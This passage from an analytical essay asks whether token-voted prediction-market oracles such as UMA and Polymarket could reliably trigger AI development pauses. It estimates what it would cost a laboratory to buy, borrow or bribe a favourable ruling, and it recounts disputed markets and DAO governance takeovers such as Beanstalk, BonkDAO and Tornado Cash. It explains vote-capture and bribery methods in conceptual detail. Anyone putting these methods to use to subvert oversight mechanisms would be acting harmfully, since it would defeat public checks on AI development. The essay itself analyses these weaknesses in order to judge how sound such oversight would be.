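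States could push a ruling in either direction. A government might protect its own laboratories from a pause and welcome one for a foreign competitor, but it might also be in conflict with a company at home. In February 2026 President Trump said federal agencies had been told to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. A regulator therefore cannot assume that its own government is neutral about the result, although the dispute does not show that officials would corrupt an oracle.

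Several of these parties might pool their money, but adding up their stakes would count some of them twice, because the value of a laboratory's shares already reflects its expected profits. Nor can one side's stakes be subtracted from the other's, since a bidding war would reward the richer side whether or not it was right. The deposits have to cover the larger side's stakes, because a designer does not know in advance which ruling will be true.

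### Putting a figure on the stake

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the updated prospectus filed on 2 November, helps in estimating one laboratory's stake. Nolan reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but its adjusted operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and certain charitable charges, was 15%.

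These figures support several rough estimates of what avoiding a three-month pause might be worth. The last column assumes $10 million in bets and a 65% threshold.

| Basis for the estimate | Outside stake | Deposits needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% of quarterly revenue | $170 million | $277 million |
| Adjusted operating profit for the quarter | $2.55 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Increase in revenue since the previous quarter | $5.4 billion | $8.3 billion |
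| All revenue for the quarter | $17 billion | $26.2 billion |

The last estimate is probably too high for a pause that stops training but leaves existing models on sale. The revenue increase is a better guide if growth depends on releasing new models. Lost revenue and lost profit differ, but perhaps not by much over three months, because a company that has already committed to buying computing power cannot quickly cut its costs. None of the estimates accounts for customers who leave during a pause and never return.

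Even the lowest estimate requires 36 times the $7.7 million in deposits that UMA's voters could not always supply. Anthropic would have little trouble funding an attack on that scale, as it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. These figures measure motive and means, but they are not evidence that Anthropic or any other laboratory intends to buy a ruling.

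Larger deposits would also be expensive to maintain. Liu and colleagues estimate that a reward pool of about $480 would attract enough voters in 99% of the markets their protocol could secure, even when checking the evidence costs each voter $4 on average. But that estimate leaves out what depositors could earn by investing elsewhere. At 4% interest, keeping $8.3 billion ready would cost about $330 million a year.

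### What it costs to control a vote

The formula counts the full value of the attacker's tokens as a loss, which is correct only if someone confiscates the tokens or they become worthless. Otherwise the attacker needs a lot of money for a short time and may get most of it back.

Suppose an attacker buys $6.5 million of tokens, wins a vote and sells them after the price falls 20%. The loss is $1.3 million plus trading costs. If the attacker instead borrows the tokens for ten days at 10% annual interest, the interest is about $18,000 and the lender bears the fall in price. The attacker may have to put up collateral but gets it back after returning the tokens.

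Buying a majority can take more capital than is already deposited in the vote, because each new deposit also enlarges the total. If honest voters have deposited $10 million, a newcomer needs $18.6 million in additional tokens to hold 65% of the enlarged total. The purchases may also drive up the token's price. Buying or bribing existing voters doesn't enlarge the total, because their deposits already count towards it.

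UMA allows an attacker to act late. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* states that people can deposit tokens and have them count in a vote until the stage for submitting sealed answers ends. UMA says this stage lasts 24 hours. Depositors must wait to withdraw their tokens, which exposes the attacker to a fall in the token price but does not make a bad ruling more expensive if the price holds.

UMA's penalties do not close this gap. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that slashing transfers tokens to voters who answered correctly, and that the winning vote determines which answer counts as correct. A corrupt majority would therefore take tokens from the honest minority. The attackers would also keep earning the ordinary rewards for depositing tokens, which do not depend on how they vote. UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0* introduced an emergency procedure that can bypass the vote, but a penalty that depends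 on someone using emergency powers is much less certain than the one in Liu and colleagues' proof.

Bribery can be cheaper still because the briber doesn't have to buy the tokens. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) models a voter who accepts a bribe only if the bribe, minus the stake used in the attack and any slashing, exceeds the honest reward. If a winning voter keeps their stake and faces no penalty, the bribe only has to exceed the honest reward. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) also finds that slashing can increase the money needed for an attack. For an AI trigger, prosecution or the loss of a licence could add to the attacker's expected loss.

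### Would corruption destroy the token's value?

Deb and colleagues show how the risk of losing their investment can fail to keep token holders honest, even if a false ruling would send the token's price to zero. Defenders of token voting often rely on this risk, arguing that holders would vote honestly because a visibly false ruling would ruin trust in the oracle and make the token's price collapse.

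Suppose 1,000 voters each hold $10,000 of tokens and earn $50 for an honest vote. A briber offers each of them $60 for a false vote if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds. A voter who expects the attack to fail expects to earn $10 more by voting falsely. A voter who expects it to succeed expects to lose the tokens either way, and gains $1 by accepting the bribe. If all 1,000 accept, the briber pays $1,000 and the voters lose $10 million.

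The voters share the loss from the fall in price, but each keeps their own bribe. The briber still has to convince them that it can pay up to about $39,000 if the attack falls just short of a 65% threshold, which a large company could easily do.

The calculation assumes that no voter expects to decide the result alone. Someone with 40% of the voting weight can defeat the attack by refusing the bribe, and would want compensation for the whole expected fall in the value of their tokens, so large holders can make this kind of bribery more expensive. But no bribe is necessary if the large holder is the company that wants the ruling.

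The defenders' reply works best when everyone can see that the ruling is false, the attackers own their tokens and cannot sell before the price falls, and their loss would exceed their total gain. A disputed ruling on whether a laboratory's safeguards were "adequate" may not meet the first condition, because traders may not agree that the ruling was wrong. Attackers who borrow their tokens do not meet the second. Liu and colleagues also point out that the fall in token price has no fixed relation to the gain from a particular market and does not compensate the people harmed.

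*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018) describes a prediction market designed to strengthen this deterrent. Anyone can challenge an answer by putting up tokens, and further challenges require more. If one successful challenge involves more than 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one per possible answer, and token holders have up to 60 days to choose one. Traders should abandon a version built on a false answer, leaving its tokens worthless, while people who chose the true version keep theirs.

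The split makes the people who supported the false answer bear the loss, provided enough traders can recognise the truth and move to the right version. It would still be an awkward trigger for AI policy, because the law would have to specify which version a regulator follows, and a laboratory could gain up to 60 days of training if nothing stopped it during the split. A laboratory that expected to gain $5.4 billion from continued training might also accept losing all of its $1 billion in tokens.

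## How token votes have settled disputed markets

The cost of buying a ruling depends partly on how voters behave when nobody is paying them. UMA's token holders rule on Polymarket's disputed markets, and there is a long public record of their votes. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of these votes from before June 2026, and more than half concerned answers that someone had proposed too soon. The rulings that caused the most anger were about what a contract meant or what counted as proof, which are the questions where a large voter has the most influence.

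### From a proposal to a vote

Every Polymarket contract has written rules that specify a source, an end date and how to treat unusual cases. After the event, a proposer selects an outcome and posts a bond. According to Polymarket, the bond is typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the outcome by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final and the proposer collects a reward.

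A $750 bond discourages careless answers but not someone who could win millions from a false one. The main protection is the other traders, who would lose those millions and can object for $750. A contract on an obscure AI test might have so few traders that nobody would be watching during the two hours allowed for objections.

After a market's first dispute, the software opens a replacement question and accepts a new proposal, so traders can correct an obvious mistake within hours. UMA's voters still rule on the original question, but their answer settles only the abandoned round, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin's (2026) audit of UMA's newest contract for Polymarket. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA's voters decide the market.

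Before that vote, traders have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence in UMA's chat channels. The vote takes about 48 hours more, and Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records. The median time from a second dispute to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the version of the contract. If a laboratory may keep training until the oracle rules, it could gain most of a week by filing two disputes, at a cost of $1,500 in lost bonds.

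Voting has two 24-hour stages. Voters first submit sealed answers, which they can change as often as they like until the stage ends, according to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*. They then reveal them. They can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", or rule that the proposal came too early. An "unknown" result splits the payout evenly, while a "too early" ruling sends the market back for a new proposal.

Sealed answers make it harder for voters to copy one another, but voters can still say how they plan to vote. UMA advises voters to read its guidance and the text of the question, and says that members discuss disputes at length in the chat channels. A large token holder can use those channels to announce its vote and persuade others to follow.

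OpenZeppelin (2022) described an earlier design in which a little over 50% of the votes could decide a question. UMA has since raised the threshold to 65%. If no answer reaches it, or too few tokens are voted, the question rolls over into the next round. UMA slashes voters who miss a vote or vote for a losing answer.

### Who may propose, and who may overrule

Some Polymarket markets now restrict who can propose an outcome, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that UMA approved a new contract in August 2025 that accepts proposals only from a list of experienced proposers. Polymarket Guide's *What Changed?* says the change was made because many people, often first-time proposers, were submitting answers too early and stalling markets.

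Polymarket chooses which markets use the list. The list contained 177 addresses by November 2025, and UMA revises it every month based on each proposer's record over the previous six months. UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. The comparison is too short to separate the effect of the list from a change in the kinds of market that closed.

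Nechepurenko found that in November 2025 one address made 45% of the proposals under the new contract and five made 71%. The first proposal matched the final result in 99.9% of the settled questions Nechepurenko could compare. Concentration among proposers is less dangerous than among voters because other people can still dispute a proposal. However, if the listed proposers all made no proposal, the market would stay open.

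Polymarket overhauled its contracts in 2026, giving trusted staff a larger role in settling markets. By late November it listed the new contracts as deployed alongside the old ones. A component called OracleAggregator now collects results from approved reporting systems and sends the final one to the market. In the UMA system that OpenZeppelin audited in July, a result counts only once an authorised "resolver" settles the question. Managers can change the bond, the challenge period and the list of proposers for a single question. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve a market directly.

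The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (June 2026) stated that Polymarket could not override a UMA vote. That seems truer of the company's practice than of its technical powers. Nechepurenko notes that even the older contracts let administrators pause a market, reset it or, after a safety period, resolve it manually. They rarely intervened. Records up to November 2025 contain 17 pauses or flags and ten other administrative events.

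These powers might let an administrator stop a corrupt vote, but an attacker who influenced the administrator would not need any tokens. OpenZeppelin audited the new system and found no critical or high-severity flaws. It assumed that everyone with special permissions would act honestly, so the audit is no evidence that they would resist a bribe or a threat.

OpenZeppelin found that changing one global setting could have cut any number of markets off from UMA, leaving only Polymarket's administrators or arbitrators able to resolve them. UMA fixed this, but the software still doesn't limit how long a question can remain open or how long a laboratory could train while waiting for a ruling.

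### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known suspected capture of a UMA vote happened in March 2025. A Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April drew about $7 million in trades. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Someone proposed "yes" anyway, other traders challenged it, and the final ruling was "yes".

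One large UMA holder cast roughly a quarter of the votes on Polymarket's Ukraine mineral deal market. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack. In *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, Jakobson blamed the holder and a flaw in Polymarket's oracle system.

The large holder had a quarter of the votes, so under a 65% threshold "yes" also needed voters with another 40% of the total. Those voters may have read the contract the same way, held bets of their own or expected the large holder's side to win. Rahman and colleagues cite this as an example of voters following a large holder. Because UMA seals its votes, the others would probably have had to learn the holder's preference from the chat channels or from past behaviour.

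Other people blamed negligence. Polymarket issued a clarification only after voters had committed their answers. Voters could have changed those answers only if the first stage of voting was still open. Even then, a voter who expected the others to keep their answers had a reason to do the same, because outvoted voters lose tokens.

The profits also appeared small, which weakens the theory that the holder voted "yes" to win a bet, though the holder could still have bet through accounts that nobody has linked to their UMA tokens. The evidence suggests that the ruling was wrong and that one voter had great influence over it, but it does not establish that anyone bought the ruling.

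Even if the voters were merely careless, that is a problem for a market used to trigger action on AI. If such voters can approve a false answer when little money is at stake, a laboratory facing a costly pause might only need to encourage their carelessness. It could make sure a favourable answer came first, argue for it in the chat channels and hope that any correction arrived too late.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

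Unlike the minerals market, where the disputed answer came before the event, a 2026 Polymarket contract involved an event that was disclosed only after the deadline. The contract asked whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May at an average of $77,135 each, its first sale since 2022, and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June.

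Proposers twice answered "no", and traders disputed both answers. Those who had bet on "yes" argued that the date of the sale should decide the outcome. One had staked $19,610 and stood to receive about $200,000. Polymarket told voters in a note that no company statement, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed the sale within the contract's timeframe, and that later confirmation did not qualify. While the vote was pending, "yes" shares cost 12 cents, even though the filing had already confirmed the sale.

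The voters ruled "no", and Liu and colleagues cite a July news report that traders had sued Polymarket over the ruling. Two versions of the contract with later deadlines had already resolved to "yes" without a dispute, so traders on both sides could accept that the company had sold bitcoin and still disagree about whether the sale had to be disclosed by the deadline.

Eric Conner, an analyst quoted in The Defiant, accused large holders of exploiting ambiguous rules to save their own bets. That is possible, but the ruling also followed Polymarket's note, so voters with no bets could have reached it by doing as Polymarket told them. Polymarket's interpretation may have influenced the outcome more than any holder's tokens did.

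More than $60 million in trades had passed through the market. The amount at risk was probably much lower, because trading volume counts a share again each time somebody resells it.

A similar contract about AI would reward secrecy. Suppose it depends on whether a model crosses a capability threshold by 30 June. The laboratory sees the model cross it on 25 June but publishes the result on 2 July. Under the interpretation Polymarket adopted for Strategy, the contract would resolve to "no". The laboratory could avoid the trigger by waiting a week to publish, without buying tokens or lying.

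### The Iran peace market

In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. This led to a dispute over Polymarket's $345 million market on peace between the two countries, because the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported on 15 June that the dispute was still unresolved and that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

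Nine holders with half the votes between them could block every answer under the 65% rule and keep traders' money locked up from one round to the next, although they could not impose an answer.

The dispute also made the price hard to interpret. NexusFi's *Trading Prediction Market Resolution*, a guide from a trading community, records that a contract on a permanent peace deal by 15 June traded at 21.9% the day before the deadline. It had spent most of May between 3% and 12%, then jumped briefly to 28% when President Trump said the two countries would sign the next day. One community member thought an extended ceasefire or an unsigned framework would not count.

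Anyone using that price to guide a decision would have had to separate doubt about whether the governments would sign something from doubt about whether UMA's voters would call it permanent. A price trigger for AI would have the same problem if its contract used a term such as "sustained" autonomy. The price might rise because traders expected a more capable model, or only because they expected voters to apply a looser definition.

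### Who holds the votes, and who has a bet

Rahman and colleagues used public data on UMA voting to measure how many wallets control the result. In figures from October 2025, the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%. If they voted together, the top five could block any ruling and the top 13 could pass one.

*The Wall Street Journal* examined blockchain records in May 2026 and reached a similar result by a different measure. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports its findings:

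- The ten largest wallets had more than half the voting power in most disputes.
- At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result.

Counting wallets can make voting power look less or more concentrated than it is. One person may control several wallets, and a single wallet may hold tokens that belong to many people. Nechepurenko gives a similar warning about the addresses used for proposals and disputes, since blockchain records alone do not identify the people behind them.

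The 60% figure shows how many voters could easily have a conflict of interest, not how many did, because a voter with a Polymarket account may have no bet on the disputed market. The one-in-five figure is a better measure of actual conflicts, but it counts a dispute even if the voter with a bet held very few tokens or voted against their own interest. It also misses bets placed through accounts that investigators could not link to a voter, and it does not measure how many rulings such voters changed.

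Some conflicts of interest were open. The group UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as "Scout" after allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding bets in them, and argued that the alternative was disinterested voters who didn't understand the markets. This argument has some merit, because people who trade in a market have usually read its rules, and paying disinterested voters to do the same work costs money. But Scout was defending votes by bettors. A laboratory that would lose months of training if the answer were "yes" may understand the question better than anyone, but its vote would be worthless as evidence.

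Chepkova explains that leaving disputes to outside token holders strengthened Polymarket's claim to be a decentralised offshore platform beyond the reach of the American derivatives regulator. An AI regulator would have no such reason to leave disputes to outsiders.

### How often disputes arise

Most markets close without a dispute. Nechepurenko's data, which run to November 2025, contain 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Only 253 of those disputes challenged a replacement question, the point from which a vote can decide the market. It is therefore hard to argue that large holders routinely rewrite results.

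Most votes also don't involve a disagreement about the facts. Liu and colleagues sorted UMA's votes by final answer and found that 54% were "too early", 25% "yes", 19% "no" and 2% "unknown". In a typical case, someone might propose a result before the contract allowed it. Token voters seem to do the tedious work of correcting this well, and the list of approved proposers should reduce the need for it.

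This classification records what the voters decided, so a premature answer that they wrongly accepted appears as an ordinary "yes", as happened in the minerals market. The 54% figure therefore includes only the mistakes that voters caught.

The number of disputes is also growing. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026, already above the total for 2025. Growth in the number of markets may explain much of this, and the dispute rate may not have risen.

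A low average rate is only limited reassurance for a market that controls AI development. Many of Polymarket's questions concern sports scores or asset prices, where the answer is easy to check and nobody gains from the ruling outside the market. An interested party would attack the market where the ruling was worth most and the wording left room for argument, and both conditions are likely to hold for a capability threshold.

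### Why unclear wording favours large voters

UMA's rewards encourage voters to vote the way they expect the majority to vote. Suppose a voter thinks "yes" will win with probability *p*, gains *g* for voting with the winning side and loses *s* for voting against it. A "yes" vote has an expected payoff of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*s*, and a "no" vote has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*g* − *ps*. The first exceeds the second by (2*p* − 1)(*g* + *s*), so a voter who cares only about rewards should vote "yes" whenever *p* is above one half, and should use their own reading of the contract only to help predict how others will vote.

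Voters can expect one another to support the truth when the facts are plain, but they have no obvious answer to agree on when two readings are both reasonable. A large holder's known preference can then become the best guide to the result.

The 65% threshold gives that holder another advantage. The table assumes that every deposited token votes and that one bloc supports "yes".

| Votes held by the bloc | Other votes needed for "yes" | Other votes needed for "no" |
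|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 25% | 53% | 87% |
| 45.6% | 36% | "No" cannot win |

A bloc with a quarter of the votes needs just over half of the remaining votes to win. When the question has a clear answer, the bloc would have to persuade that many voters to approve a false one. When the question is ambiguous, the other voters might split evenly without any persuasion, leaving the bloc's side with 62.5% of the total, slightly short of what it needs. A bloc with 45.6%, the share held by the five largest wallets, would win easily after an even split.

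An outvoted minority would also find it hard to prove anything improper had happened. Reporters could check whether Ukraine had signed a deal, but they could not prove that a voter was dishonest about the meaning of "permanent". Large deposits therefore offer less protection in such disputes, because a reviewer who cannot tell which answer was false cannot confiscate anyone's tokens for supporting it. Liu and colleagues say that their π/α condition does not cover ambiguous markets.

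Rahman and colleagues collected several ways market wording has failed. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore a jacket and matching trousers that some reporters called a suit and others did not. The Defiant values the market on this question at $237 million. A market on a couple's divorce assumed they were married, which nobody had established. In Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared one winner, while international media and democracy watchdogs reported that another candidate had received more votes.

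AI contracts could fail in each of these ways. The word "autonomously" has borderline cases, as "suit" does. A question about the risk from releasing a model may be based on the assumption that the laboratory will release it rather than use it internally. Contract writers also need to specify whose score counts if a laboratory and an outside evaluator report different ones.

### Clarifications as a route to capture

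When a question's wording doesn't settle the outcome, the market's operator can publish a clarification, and anyone who influences the clarification may not need to influence the vote. Polymarket says that clarifications cannot change a question's fundamental intent and that UMA's voters should consider them. It also invites users to request them in its chat channels. Clarifications are useful when a contract has a genuine gap, but Polymarket decides what the original intent was, and the users who request them may have money on the answer.

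Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, affecting 1,350 of the 185,550 questions. The next table shows when they arrived. It counts each pairing of a clarification with a request to the oracle, so the same clarification can appear more than once if a dispute reset the market.

| When the clarification arrived | Pairings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first request to the oracle | 58 | 3.4% |
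| After that request, before anyone proposed an answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a dispute or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the proposal that followed a reset | 60 | 3.5% |
| After the oracle settled that request | 51 | 3.0% |

The software usually sends its request when the market opens, so most notes arrived when people could already hold bets but before anyone had proposed an answer. About 13% arrived after a proposer had put money behind one outcome, when the note's writer could often see whom the note would help.

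Nechepurenko cautions that the order of events does not show cause. Creators clarify the questions that are already confusing, so a creator who adds a late note may be responding to a dispute rather than trying to steer it. A note added after settlement may concern a request that no longer mattered. The data show how often there was a chance to influence a ruling, but not how often anyone used it.

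Polymarket's new contracts keep a permanent history of these notes, which makes changes harder to hide, but they do not force voters to follow the notes. OpenZeppelin describes the notes as informational and assumes that UMA's voters will take them into account immediately. However, a voter who has already sealed an answer may not see a new note before the first stage ends.

Rahman and colleagues describe ways to treat traders more fairly, such as announcing notes in advance, always publishing them at the same hour and cancelling standing orders beforehand. These steps protect people from trading on old wording but do not prevent a note from favouring one side.

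A laboratory could seek such a note by respectable means. It could tell the operator that a threshold for "independent" work should exclude any task in which an engineer restarted the model, and give technical reasons that outsiders would struggle to assess. If the operator agreed, honest voters following the note would produce the ruling the laboratory wanted. The ballots would show no evidence of vote-buying, and nobody could confiscate the voters' tokens for following the published rules.

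## How votes have been borrowed, bribed or seized in token-governed systems

An interested party that cannot get a favourable reading of a contract might try to take over the vote. Many crypto projects have faced such attempts because they operate as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which holders of a governance token vote on proposals and software carries out whatever passes. Most takeovers end in theft, since a proposal can move the DAO's money.

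Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues examined 28 attacks and incidents in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024). In half of them, someone used a large holding of tokens to try to win a vote. Nine exploited faults in code, nine exploited voters' habits or the websites they voted through, and four involved bribery or bought voting rights; some combined methods. Almost all the critical weaknesses that security audits had found were faults in code, so a clean audit of an oracle's software is weak evidence that nobody can buy its votes.

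### Beanstalk: votes borrowed within one transaction

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price. In April 2022 an attacker used Beanstalk's voting system to cause about $182 million in losses, and kept about $76 million.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how the attacker deposited some of Beanstalk's tokens to gain the right to submit a proposal, then waited the 24 hours required before an emergency vote. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the software undoes the whole transaction.

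The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and deposited it in Beanstalk, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass the proposal and carry it out immediately. The proposal sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* attributes the attack to a rule that measured voting power at that moment instead of at an earlier checkpoint.

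The attacker paid little more than the loan fee for the votes. Nobody could step in once the transaction began, and the 24-hour wait did not help because the attacker had presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. Beanstalk had paid for a security audit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor later said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, and that the developers disputed this.

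A flash loan would not work against UMA, because its votes last for days and depositors have to wait to withdraw their tokens, but an ordinary loan might. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an episode in early 2022 in which the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to sway a vote, then returned it without voting after others noticed. A similar attempt at the lending service Compound failed a few days later.

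### Steem: votes cast with customers' deposits

Steem is a blockchain built for social media. Its token holders elect 20 main "witnesses", who process transactions and decide which software changes to adopt. In February 2020 Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website, along with its large holding of tokens. The community had understood that these tokens would not be used to vote in elections, and the witnesses froze them.

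In March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens that their customers had left on deposit, so they did not have to buy any. Their votes helped replace the witnesses with others who lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, but much of the community left anyway and started a copy of the blockchain, called Hive, that excluded Sun's holding.

Users could leave because they could take a copy of their balances with them. A regulator bound by an oracle's ruling could switch to another oracle only if the law allowed it.

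Any exchange that holds a large share of a voting token has the same opportunity. In October 2022 Binance assigned itself the voting rights to its customers' tokens in Uniswap, another exchange, and later called this an accident. An AI company might not need to buy oracle tokens if someone at an exchange that held them were willing to help.

### Build Finance and the takeovers of 2026: votes that nobody opposed

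An attacker only has to outvote the token holders who vote. Feichtinger and colleagues measured 26 DAOs in March 2024 and found that holders had used an average of 5% of all tokens in recent votes.

On 9 February 2022, an attacker proposed that Build Finance give them the power to create new BUILD tokens. Members urged one another in the project's chat channel to vote against the proposal, and defeated it. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and tried again. Nobody noticed the second proposal, and it passed. The attacker then created new BUILD tokens and exchanged them for the other assets in BUILD's trading pools, taking about $470,000. Part of the attacker's voting stake came from ordinary purchases on exchanges. Nobody reversed the takeover.

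Three takeovers in 2026 followed the same pattern with more money at stake.

| Project | Approximate cost of the votes | Assets exposed | Assets the attacker got away with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BonkDAO, July | $4.4 million | $21.2 million | $21.2 million |
| Term, August | $1,200 | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Neutron, September | $20,200 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million |

BonkDAO required votes from only 1% of all BONK tokens to pass a proposal. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that one wallet bought and borrowed just over that amount in the two days before voting closed. Votes for the proposal outnumbered votes against it by more than 1,200 to 1. The software sent the treasury to the attacker in the same transaction that closed the vote. The proposal had been public for six days, with the transfer listed among its instructions.

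The $4.4 million was mostly a temporary outlay. Rekt's anonymous article *BonkDAO* reports that the voting wallet sold $5.3 million of BONK, starting about an hour after the theft. Some of the voting tokens were borrowed, so this figure does not show the attacker's profit on them, but it suggests that the tokens kept most of their value long enough to be resold. Nobody had been charged when Rekt published its account.

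At Term, a lending service, depositors could vote only if they converted their shares into a separate token, and hardly anyone had. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, found that a deposit of about half an ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, gave one wallet 90.7% of the votes over the largest pool of money. A second wallet held all the active votes over the other pools.

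The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) describes two protections Term had against this, a seven-day delay before approved proposals took effect and a depositor veto during that delay. The attacker's proposal had the title of a routine change, but its first instructions cut the delay to zero. Nobody has publicly explained why a vote could remove this protection. Term then permanently closed the affected vaults to new deposits.

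Neutron was a blockchain that its developers had moved into long-term maintenance. An attacker deposited the voting tokens 12 minutes before a fast-tracked vote closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). The vote gave the attacker control of two applications, but this time others could limit the damage. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million. The operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, then stopped their network for more than 24 hours. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) adds that they moved tokens from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of companies controlled. The operators could do this only because most of the stolen assets had not yet left their networks.

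Attacks also fail when somebody notices them in time. In March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens in a vote that threatened $1.08 million at Moonwell, another lender. The proposal quickly reached the required turnout, but opponents then began voting. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* put the opposition at 68% while voting was still open, although some members feared that the attacker was holding back more tokens. Moonwell also had an emergency group that could override the vote. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that voters at the Reserve project defeated a proposal much like BonkDAO's within 24 hours. Hypernative had an interest in reporting this, since it sells monitoring services and Reserve was a customer. In August Binance's security team helped stop a proposal against a $1.2 million treasury with less than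 48 hours to spare, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*.

These prices do not show what it would cost to control a busy oracle. Term had almost no voters, and Neutron's developers were no longer expanding it. For every DAO that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, the two largest decentralised exchanges had fewer tokens for sale than the voting rights that holders had assigned, though the count left out conventional exchanges. Some DAOs that looked profitable to attack were also left alone. The treasury of one, Ampleforth, was worth about five times its assigned votes, not counting its own tokens, yet the survey records no theft there.

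### Tornado Cash: a proposal that hid its effect

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its TORN tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one voters had already accepted, and the voters approved it too.

The new proposal contained an instruction that let the attacker delete its code. After voters approved the proposal, the attacker replaced its code with different code that let them withdraw TORN tokens and control further votes. The attacker needed enough tokens to make a proposal but not enough to win the vote, because honest voters supplied the majority. The community regained control largely because the attacker chose to return it through another proposal, which passed.

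An oracle's voters approve answers rather than software, so nobody could swap a ruling's code in this way, but imitating something routine would still work. Suppose an AI contract repeats last year's text on a capability threshold but adds a clause excluding tests run with outside tools. Voters who remember the old contract could approve the answer that fits it, or they could follow the new clause without noticing that it has made the threshold meaningless.

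### Compound: open buying and a negotiated retreat

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by the pseudonymous trader Humpy, won a vote at Compound after buying tokens on the open market. Proposal 289 would have moved 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into an investment product run by the group. The vote was 51.84% to 48.16%, according to Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

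Critics had anticipated some of this. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* describes how an analyst found 325,000 tokens that someone had withdrawn from the same exchange and assigned to new addresses, 75,000 short of the number needed for a valid vote. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) counts 29 wallets that had bought tokens over the previous four months and together held more than 680,000, so the analyst had found fewer than half of the tokens.

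The group had lost two earlier votes, and each new proposal drew fewer votes against it. Opponents may have assumed the third would fail too. A burst of votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, the final one eight minutes before voting closed, which left little time for anyone to respond.

This takeover was not cheap in the way Term's was. At the price implied by the proposal, 680,000 COMP tokens were worth about $33 million, more than the sum at issue. But the group still owned the tokens after the vote, so its real cost was the trading fees and any fall in the tokens' price.

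Not everyone agreed that the Compound vote was an attack. Humpy called the accusations unfounded, and the group had bought its votes under the rules. The critic who raised the alarm, quoted in The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*, thought it would be an attack if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of all the other delegates.

Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the Golden Boys settled, giving up the proposal in return for a new product that would pay holders of COMP. Compound's voters later gave someone the power to veto proposals. The Golden Boys had reason to settle because they owned millions of dollars of COMP, which would have lost value if Compound had collapsed. An AI laboratory that bought an oracle's tokens to influence a single ruling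 would have much less interest in the oracle's future.

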